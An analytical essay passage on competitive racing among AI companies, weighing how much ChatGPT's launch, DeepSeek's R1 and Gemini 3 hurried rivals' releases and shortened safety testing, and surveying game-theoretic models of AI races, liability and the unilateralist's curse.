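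Meta's release dates can be misleading about whether its models were responses to ChatGPT. Llama appeared less than three months after ChatGPT, but it was a set of models for researchers, with no chatbot for the public, and Meta had released OPT in much the same way before ChatGPT existed. (Meta controlled access to Llama, but within about a week someone had posted the model on the internet for anyone to download.) Llama 2 came later but looks more like a response to ChatGPT, because it included a version that Meta had trained for conversation with human feedback, and businesses could use it. Even so, Meta could have wanted both for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

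Anthropic had held Claude back out of concern that releasing it would speed up the field. That concern lost much of its force once the public could use comparable chatbots. Nothing suggests that Anthropic lowered its safety standards to launch. A release can therefore lead a rival to launch sooner without weakening the rival's safety checks, so anyone measuring the harm done by ChatGPT's launch would have to count earlier releases and weaker checks separately.

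Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the competition "a race to the bottom". She worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people would use them. Bing's first week supports her concern about use, since Microsoft wrote in a blog post that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

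### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, the day after Bard opened to the public, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to develop and deploy systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Musk, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

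The letter was partly about ecosystem effects. It asked whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. It also took account of competition by calling for everyone to pause, since a company that stopped alone might only fall behind. But the pause applied to training, while most of that winter's events concerned releases. A rule against training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have allowed ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and Bard, because they ran on existing models that were no stronger.

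Timnit Gebru and other researchers who studied the harms of language models criticized the letter for dwelling on hypothetical future minds and neglecting present problems, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. West also wanted more attention to current threats and to enforcing existing laws. The two sides disagreed about which harms to put first, but both thought the companies were moving too fast.

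No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk, who signed the letter, had registered xAI about two weeks before it appeared, and the company released Grok in November. He could have sincerely wanted every developer to stop and still decided to compete because he expected the others to continue.

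## Did ChatGPT cause the race?

AI companies were already competing before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the launch did not start the race in the literal sense. People who say it did may instead mean that it led companies to release their chatbots sooner, or that it changed what they competed over and how much care they took. There is good evidence for both, but nobody can say with much precision how many months sooner the chatbots came out.

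### Competition before November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT largely to avoid being upstaged, as Roose reported, so its executives already thought they were in a race. They had reason to think so, since Microsoft was testing a chatbot for Bing in India, Google had LaMDA, and Anthropic had Claude. Character.AI, a start-up whose two founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, had also opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022.

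OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $79 million. OpenAI had therefore made its largest bet of the period before it knew whether the public wanted a chatbot.

Developers of image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, had competed over public access earlier in 2022. OpenAI began admitting people to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list in April. Midjourney opened a public test version in July, and Stability AI published Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September, though the dates alone don't prove that it was reacting to its rivals. Google's progress from AI Test Kitchen to Bard followed a similar course some months later.

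The growth in computing power began even earlier. Researchers estimated early in 2022 that the computation used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, or roughly quadrupled each year. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the growth at four to five times a year. Growth did not speed up sharply after 2022, as it should have done if ChatGPT had set off the build-up.

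However, a steady curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Chips get cheaper, but not four times cheaper every year, so a laboratory must keep spending more to stay on the curve. A company needs a better reason to spend billions of dollars than to spend a few million on a research project, and ChatGPT's popularity was a good reason to give investors. Without it, the growth might have slowed.

### What share prices can show

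Investors' reactions in the first weeks are useful evidence because people had not yet had time to revise their accounts of the launch. In the main study, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could make people more effective at each of the 19,265 tasks that make up 923 American occupations. They then used the mix of occupations at each listed company to calculate how exposed its workforce was to the technology.

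They then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the most exposed group with the least exposed. Between 30 November and 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed group earned 0.44% a day more, after adjustment for market-wide movements, or almost 5% more over the two weeks. The difference shrank to 0.35% a day when they adjusted for five standard risk factors, and it remained when they left out technology companies or compared only companies in the same industry. They found no similar gap just before or after the two weeks, and the gain did not reverse over the following three months.

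This careful study shows that investors expected ChatGPT to raise the value of companies whose staff did work it could help with or replace. It does not measure whether Google or Anthropic changed a release date. It also compares companies with one another, so it cannot show whether the launch raised the value of the market as a whole. The researchers chose the two-week window because ChatGPT was getting a lot of attention on Twitter, but windows of one and three weeks gave similar results.

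The result is striking because programmers had been able to use closely related models for most of a year before ChatGPT launched. Investors could have worked out during that time what such models might do to a company's wage bill, but many seem to have done so only when they could try one themselves. This supports the view that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it made people aware of a technology that already existed.

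But investors could have learned the same thing from another release. Eisfeldt and colleagues noticed a second run of unusually high returns for exposed companies in early March 2023, just before GPT-4 came out. They could not repeat their test on it because people had long known that GPT-4 was coming and were learning only how good it was and when it would arrive. So the study does not show how much of December's change in prices would otherwise have happened in March.

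Other studies have mixed results. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes one that found that Italian companies more exposed to ChatGPT did worse than others during Italy's temporary ban on it. Several more found that AI-related cryptocurrency assets rose after the launch, which is decent evidence only of excitement. Yet Pietrzak (2023), also covered in the review, found very little reaction when companies mentioned ChatGPT in their regulatory filings.

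ChatGPT was also not the only release to move share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 releases of leading models since 2024. In the days around these releases, shares that had tended to rise and fall with the use of AI did better than shares that had not.

Gains over longer periods are much harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *They’re Calling It the AI Bull Market* reports that share prices had risen since ChatGPT's launch by 150% for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, and by 142% for Meta. Nvidia's customers were buying chips for AI, but Meta was also recovering from a long slump, and there is no good way to separate ChatGPT's effect on its shares from other causes.

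### Money, priorities and testing after the launch

Microsoft announced its $10 billion deal with OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, but the two companies were reported to be discussing a new investment in October 2022, before the launch. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or sped up the deal.

Investment figures for the whole industry are more persuasive. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure, while total private investment in AI fell slightly. A general boom in AI investment therefore wouldn't explain the increase, though the figures can't separate ChatGPT's influence from that of GPT-4 and the other releases of 2023.

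In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, one participant guessed that ChatGPT's launch was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Someone replied that the launch may have been "a really destructive decision" but rejected the figure. They argued that ChatGPT had a large effect because people greatly underestimated what language models could do, and that people would have realized this sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. On that view, the launch only brought the investment forward.

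The reply seems right about the direction of the correction, but it may go too far. A company that gets money a few months early can still buy chips and hire researchers a few months early, and it may keep any lead it gains. Even if all $10 billion was extra, it would be only 2 to 5% of AI investment, which is $200 to $500 billion when counted broadly. An increase of that size might bring much more powerful systems forward by some weeks. ChatGPT quite possibly had a large effect on the release of chatbots but rather little on the longer-term progress of AI.

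The strongest evidence that the launch changed how companies behaved comes from inside Google, where managers moved safety staff to product work and told reviewers to accept lower scores. OpenAI's testing did not shrink so quickly. It spent six months testing GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times report. If testing continued until the release in March, more than half of it took place after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI could apparently keep to a long test while it was ahead, although Microsoft was showing an early version of the same model to the public by February.

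### The winter of 2022–23 without ChatGPT

If OpenAI's executives had decided in mid-November to wait, the chatbots most likely to reach a mass audience first would have been Microsoft's Bing chatbot and an OpenAI chatbot based on GPT-4. Microsoft was already testing its chatbot and launched it ten weeks after ChatGPT, while OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. Anthropic was holding Claude back, so it probably would not have gone first.

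Google's position is harder to judge. Goldman quotes Sundar Pichai as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that it still had many problems at the time and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google. Bard opened to the public in March 2023, so if he meant a few months after November 2022, ChatGPT would hardly have changed Google's timing. He more likely meant a few months after March, since Google had to reassign staff and relax its reviews to be ready by then. He was also speaking almost three years later, and as the head of a company that had lost the lead, he had an obvious reason to say that it had been nearly ready.

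The real dates of the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 are also only a rough guide, because both companies chose them after seeing ChatGPT succeed. Without that success Microsoft might have run a longer trial, and OpenAI might have kept GPT-4 for programmers at first. The next chatbot might also have failed. If the public had first met this technology as "Sydney", with no popular product to compare it with, executives might have drawn the same lesson as they did from Meta's Galactica and waited another year. (They might also have drawn the opposite lesson, as millions of people would still have wanted to try it.)

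A reasonable guess is that ChatGPT brought the race in public chatbots forward by three to six months, though one month or a full year would not be very surprising. The estimate is based on the dates of a few products and on what executives later said they had planned, and no one can check it by observing what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Three to six months is short compared with the preceding decade of growth in computing, but it is about as long as all of GPT-4's testing. That length of time also helps explain why the launch affected some companies more than others. Google had the model but had not prepared a public product, so its managers had to do several months' work quickly, whereas Microsoft had been preparing a product anyway.

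### DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

If ChatGPT's effect came from surprise, later surprises should have had similar effects. DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did about as well on mathematics and science tests as OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model. DeepSeek let anyone download R1. According to Taboga, it charged programmers $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

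DeepSeek reported that computing for the main training of the underlying model had cost $5.6 million and that a later stage had cost about $294,000. The larger figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts doubted it, but investors took the claims seriously enough to sell. Between the close of trading on 24 January and the close on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and an index of semiconductor companies by 9.1%, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5%. Taboga warns that these are unadjusted price changes during earnings season, and he does not try to isolate R1's share of them. The choice of dates also required judgement because most of the fall came a week after the release.

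Those investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, but they were wrong, at least for the next year or so. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Both ChatGPT and R1 gave rival companies a reason to hurry, because ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot and R1 suggested how cheaply a competitor could build a strong model.

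Sam Altman publicly called DeepSeek's R1 impressive for its price and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", in a post reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. Three days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites Wired's report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

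The dates suggest that R1 did not bring o3-mini's release forward, or did so only slightly. OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman said that the final version was ready and would come out in "a couple of weeks", according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. OpenAI released it on 31 January, exactly two weeks later. R1 may have prevented a delay of a few days. Altman wrote of "some releases", so he may have brought others forward that nobody has traced.

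OpenAI seems to have dropped some work in response to DeepSeek. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) lists DeepSeek among the threats that had led the company to declare earlier code reds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that staff are told during a code red to leave lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. Neither article lists what they set aside because of DeepSeek.

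R1 did not shorten the outside safety testing of o3-mini, because Altman had already thanked the testers on 17 January, before R1's release. It is less clear whether R1 shortened the testing of the larger model, o3, that spring. According to The Decoder, people involved told the Financial Times that testers had only days to examine o3, and that the work was less thorough and short of resources. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep pace with, while *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* also mentions DeepSeek. So R1 was at most one pressure among several. The contrast with GPT-4's six months of testing may also be exaggerated, since it seems to compare the length of a whole testing programme with the time that some testers had.

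The shorter schedules lasted. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting days with a new model when they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They also complained of limited access and the rising cost of tests. Competition between AI companies probably explains much of the change, but by then there had been so many releases that blaming any one of them would be arbitrary.

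### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several tests. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users by then, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November, the second monthly fall of the year, according to preliminary Similarweb figures that Kahn and colleagues cite. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red.

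The memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Altman delayed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He planned for the code red to last eight weeks and end with a second large product update in late January. The delay was expensive because the advertising and shopping plans were meant to bring in money. It also meant that a competitor's success slowed some of OpenAI's products. An assessment of Gemini 3's effect on safety would have to count the delay to agents as well as the rush to improve the chatbot, because agents can do damage that a chatbot can't.

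OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Sun (2025) relayed a report by The Verge that the company had moved the release from later in December to the 9th. OpenAI's executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, as saying that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn adds that some business customers had been testing the model for several weeks. OpenAI must therefore have built it before Altman sent the memo.

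These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend many months on a model and still move its release by a week or two when a rival does well. Simo acknowledged that competition had some effect when she said the code red helped. But The Verge's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI missed the date they gave, so the evidence that the release moved is only moderate.

There is also no good evidence that OpenAI shortened a safety check. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says that some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model, but they may have been worried about quality rather than danger. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that "the safety protocols have been followed", and that GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on nearly every measure of safety, including how it responds to users in mental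 distress. Her statement doesn't settle the question, because a company can shorten a protocol and then follow it fully.

The pattern of 2022 was only partly repeated. Each time, managers moved people onto the threatened product within weeks. But OpenAI had finished o3-mini before R1 appeared and GPT-5.2 before the code red, so it could hurry little except the announcement. Anthropic had probably also finished Claude Opus 5 before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3 in July 2026, since Opus 5 overtook it a few days later and no company trains a leading model that quickly. Taboga mentions speculation that American laboratories hold finished models in reserve to answer competitors' releases, but says that no public evidence confirms it.

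## Why one company's release leads others to release sooner

A company whose rival has a hit product may hurry even if its own product has not improved. An invented example with two companies shows why. Each has a working chatbot that it can release now or test for some months first. The market is worth P. The companies split it equally if they release at the same time, but if only one releases early, it gets 80% and the other gets 20%. Releasing early also costs a company an expected L in lawsuits, repairs and lost reputation, because it has tested less.

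If the rival waits, a company gets 0.5P by waiting too and 0.8P − L by releasing early. If the rival releases early, the company gets 0.2P by waiting and 0.5P − L by releasing early. Releasing early is the better choice whenever L is less than 0.3P, whatever the rival does. The table gives the results when L is 2.

| Size of the market | Both wait | One releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|
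| P = 4 | 2 each | 1.2 for the early company, 0.8 for the late one | 0 each |
| P = 10 | 5 each | 6 for the early company, 2 for the late one | 3 each |

If both companies think P is 4, they wait, because 0.3P is only 1.2. If they learn P is 10, they both rush and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off.

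The technology is the same in both rows. The only difference is that the companies have learned how many people want it, which is much of what OpenAI's rivals learned from ChatGPT's launch. A company can have reason to hurry without being sure of the demand. If it thinks P is either 4 or 10, it should hurry once it considers 10 more than about 44% likely, because the expected value of 0.3P then exceeds 2.

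*Pre-emption* means taking the 80% before a rival can. Google could no longer pre-empt OpenAI in December 2022, but it could still hope for a share closer to half the market than to a fifth. In the example, a follower has exactly as much reason to hurry as a leader, but only because of the numbers chosen. If a fast follower could get only 35% of a market worth 10, hurrying would gain it 1.5 and cost it 2, so it would wait. A successful launch therefore hurries rivals most when they think they can still catch up.

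### What the companies leave out

Suppose that each early release also harms outsiders, people who own neither company, by 6. With P at 10, a company that moves early gains 1, its rival loses 3 and outsiders lose 6, so together they are 8 worse off. If both companies release early, they have 6 between them and outsiders have lost 12, a total of −6, compared with 10 if both had waited.

Any charge above 1 on each early release would make both companies wait again. That minimum is far below the harm to outsiders, which is 6, because a company gains so little by hurrying. Economists would more often recommend a charge equal to the harm, which would also work here but would fail in a larger market. With P at 30, a company gains 9 by hurrying, while L and the charge total only 8. The charge makes the company pay for the harm to outsiders but not for the sales it takes from its rival, and society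 as a whole gains nothing when sales move from one company to another.

In the example, users gain nothing from an early release. If they gained more than 8 from each chatbot that arrived sooner, hurrying would be good on balance and a charge that stopped it would do harm.

The table takes the rival's decision as fixed, which is open to objection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar prisoner's dilemma between actors racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If hurrying makes the rival hurry too, the choice with P at 10 is between 5 and 3, and waiting is better. This objection applies well to two companies that can watch each other and respond, but less well when a company fears that its rival will launch next week without warning,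 as some of OpenAI's executives did.

### Choosing when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a fuller version of this choice. Two companies can each release a product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and release it in the second. A company that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes an accident that costs its maker L, and the maker then withdraws it. If only one company releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other company enters.

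When private tests catch every fault, whether companies release early depends on two quantities. The first is the expected return from releasing in the first period, (1 − λ) − λL, where λ is the probability that the product is unsafe. Choi and colleagues assume this return is negative, so the companies would jointly do best to wait. The second is the gain from pre-emption, δ × (k − ½) × the probability that both products are safe, where δ is the weight companies give to the second period. If this gain is larger than the expected first-period loss, each company releases early whatever the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

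Suppose λ is 20%, L is 5, k is 80% and δ is 1. Releasing early then has an expected return of 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. If the two products are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, the gain from pre-emption is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, which exceeds the loss, so both companies rush. If their risks are independent, the gain falls to 0.19, slightly less than the loss. Similar products therefore make a race more likely, because a company whose product turns out to be safe will then certainly face a competitor.

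When the risks are independent, companies that release together share the market and therefore the expected loss, which falls to 0.1 each. A company then gains by hurrying only if its rival hurries too, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Choi and colleagues call this kind of race "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. A convincing rumour of a rival's launch could start one.

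News about demand has the same effect here as in the simpler example. The model measures the cost of an accident relative to profit, so the same accident costs relatively less in a larger market. If an accident would cost seven times one period's profit and the products are alike, both companies wait. If the market then turns out to be 40% larger, the accident costs only five times one period's profit, and both rush.

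Competition can also make companies too slow to release. If private tests are poor and the products are alike, each company can learn from the other's launch, so each would rather the other go first. Fewer companies may then release early than would be best for the two combined. If the danger is high enough, neither releases early, with or without competition.

The model assumes that two identical companies cannot choose how much to spend on safety, that an accident shows up at once, and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. The last two assumptions fit a chatbot that insults its users fairly well but fit an ecosystem effect badly, since OpenAI could not have stopped its rivals' projects by taking ChatGPT offline.

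In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) lets companies choose any release date. A company's payoff is the value of its model on that date, discounted for delay, multiplied by its market share. The model improves with time, so a company without competitors waits until further improvement is no longer worth the delay. If two competitors both plan to wait that long, either can release a day earlier and take the larger share. They keep moving their dates earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second. If the first company gets 80% of the market and the second gets 20%, that happens when the model's discounted value is a quarter of what it would have reached without competition.

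Qi concludes that companies release earlier than is best for society, and that charging them for the full harm they cause others would not completely fix this. The preprint deserves less weight than the other models, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete. In its model, both companies release on the same early date and split a quarter of the full value, so each gets an eighth. Either could get a fifth by waiting, so the model should have one company release first and the other later. Qi also assumes that a better model is always safer, which is doubtful because greater ability can bring greater dangers. The argument about undercutting still holds despite both problems.

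### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

A company can also hurry by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

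Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose first that teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

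s = µ / (e × n),

with 1 as the maximum. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With µ and e both at 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. It falls if the teams are less hostile, or if µ is larger, which means that skill counts for more and skimping on safety for less.

Knowing more can make things worse. With two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities. The risk is one in three when each team knows its own, and five in twelve when every team knows them all. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions to stay in front. Ignorant teams can't tell when either would pay. (When hostility is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than private information, though knowing nothing is still the safest.)

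When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, again with a maximum of 1, so the leader is careful only when it is clearly ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it both win and stay safe. People behaved similarly in a game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, less often when they were ahead, and more often after their opponent had chosen it. These results come from exploratory analysis of a simplified game, so they are at best suggestive about executives. Google's managers did, however, relax their standards when they thought they were behind.

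Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of winning at 1, so their model can't represent the discovery that a market is larger than anyone thought. Each team in the model also chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint. The result about information depends heavily on this second assumption.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of safety research. If each company can see immediately when the other speeds up, the threat of racing in return can keep both slow. If a company can hide its newest models for a while, it can build a lead before the other reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. So although information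 about rivals can encourage risk among teams that choose only once, it can help companies that interact repeatedly to hold back. The repeated case is more realistic for AI companies because they release models every few months, but they also keep their best systems private for part of that time.

Faster information is not always better, even when companies can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that cannot start again once they stop, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop at all. If a company would learn quickly that its rival had stopped, it can keep going until the rival stops. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only very fast monitoring restores it.

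### More competitors and greater dangers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they devote more of it to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

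In a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a company may as well try to win the race because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building AGI carries a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every company would lose 30, and that AGI is worth 10 to the winner if there is no catastrophe. The winner's expected payoff is then 6 − 12, or −6. A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −12, whereas one that joins with an even chance of winning expects −9. It therefore joins, although everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if its entry raised the risk to 50%, joining would be worth −12.5 and it would do better to stay out. The argument for joining therefore depends on the company's belief that its own part makes little difference to the risk,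 and a company that wants to race has a motive to believe that.

More competitors may not always mean more danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually raise the risk, but not when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With e at 1 and µ at 10, the risk is about 0.5% with five such teams and 1.3% with two, because the winner among five is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also found that additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, players choose how far to take an activity that becomes deadly beyond an unknown point, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. Polborn and two other economists also produced the opposite result about AGI, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions and not from rival schools of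 thought.

The models also disagree about whether greater danger slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not, because the catastrophe is part of every player's payoff and so cancels out when each decides when to deploy. A company can't avoid the disaster by waiting if a rival's release would cause it anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for as long as its rival remains behind.

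Fudenberg and Koh's result there depends on two rates. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. They summarize the danger of racing as a single hazard rate. When the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. When it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable but endless racing is not. Between those limits, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A public promise or a common rule might do the most good in this middle range, since neither company would want to abandon restraint once both had adopted it.

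In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize for winning from that of the danger each laboratory imposes on the others, much as the worked example separates sales taken from a rival from harm to outsiders. In Gan's scenario, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 4% under the rule. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of that gap, but the contest's share is 65% when averaged over both orders of removing the two effects.

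These percentages are much less reliable than they look. The 75% comes from a published scenario, not an estimate, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race as fast as that scenario assumes. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other forces don't explain. It does illustrate that a company may have strong reasons to hurry even if it pays for all the danger it creates.

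Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they find that a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead competitors to slow down too, sometimes to everyone's benefit. This depends largely on the commitment being convincing, because a company that can quietly drop its promise when a rival succeeds gives that rival little reason to slow down.

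### When competition makes products safer

In the worked example, companies race because the first one keeps 80% of the market. Suppose instead that customers leave a product that has misled or embarrassed them, so that an early company ends up with only 60%. Hurrying then gains it 0.1P, or 1 when P is 10, which is less than the expected cost of 2, so both companies wait and test. An expected liability above 3 would have the same effect even if the first company kept its 80%.

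*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in safety. Much of that work is hard to distinguish from improving the product, since a chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and more useful. The article is less optimistic about catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. This difference makes sense because customers can punish a company for faults they notice, but not easily for a disaster that hasn't happened or for harm to people who never used the product. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company owns, which would make the threat of having to pay for it a much weaker deterrent.

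Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability would be right. If an accident costs society D in total and consumers gain C for every 1 of the company's profit, the company should pay

L = D / (1 + C).

When consumers gain as much from a release as the company earns, the company should pay for half the damage. It receives only half the benefit, so full liability would make it too cautious. Under this rule, a single company would release at the best time for society. With two competitors, the rule removes the conflict between the industry and the public, but each company can still gain by taking sales from the other.

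Customers and courts also respond mainly to what a product does. ChatGPT's users could leave if it gave them bad answers, and someone it harmed might sue. But neither users nor courts would penalize OpenAI for Google's managers telling their reviewers to accept lower scores. Ordinary liability and competition over quality can therefore reduce model hazards while leaving most ecosystem effects unchanged.

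### The most optimistic company decides

Companies could release models too readily even if none of them cared about market share. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that would affect all the others. Even if they all want only what is good for everyone, the step will happen more often than it should if each acts on their own judgement, because it takes only one person to go ahead, and that will be whoever views the step most favourably. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

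Suppose that releasing a model would do society a net harm of 1, and that each company's estimate of this harm has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single company has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. If five companies judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. If all five had to follow a majority vote, the chance that the majority would be mistaken is 3%.

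Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. But giving every company a veto would block too many beneficial releases. If the release had a net benefit of 1, the same errors would lead at least one of the five companies to block it 58% of the time.

The situation in late 2022 resembled this in some ways. Several companies had chatbots, most of them held back, and the company most willing to release decided for all of them. That doesn't prove the launch was a mistake, since the most optimistic judge is sometimes right. The companies' errors were also far from independent, because they had all read the same research and watched Galactica fail. When companies rely on the same evidence, each additional one adds less risk of a rogue decision than one would expect from the 58% figure.

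Their motives also differed from those in the theory. OpenAI's executives were thinking about competitors as well as the public, and a commercial reward for going first can persuade a company to release a product when it is unsure whether it should. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of an extreme version, in which developers "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. Even when companies differ less in caution, the most willing one can lead the others to release sooner. Once it has released its product, a more careful company can no longer keep such products from the public. That company then faces the choice in the worked example where its rival is already in the market and waiting leaves it with a fifth of the sales.

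## Holding a model back, and the argument for releasing early

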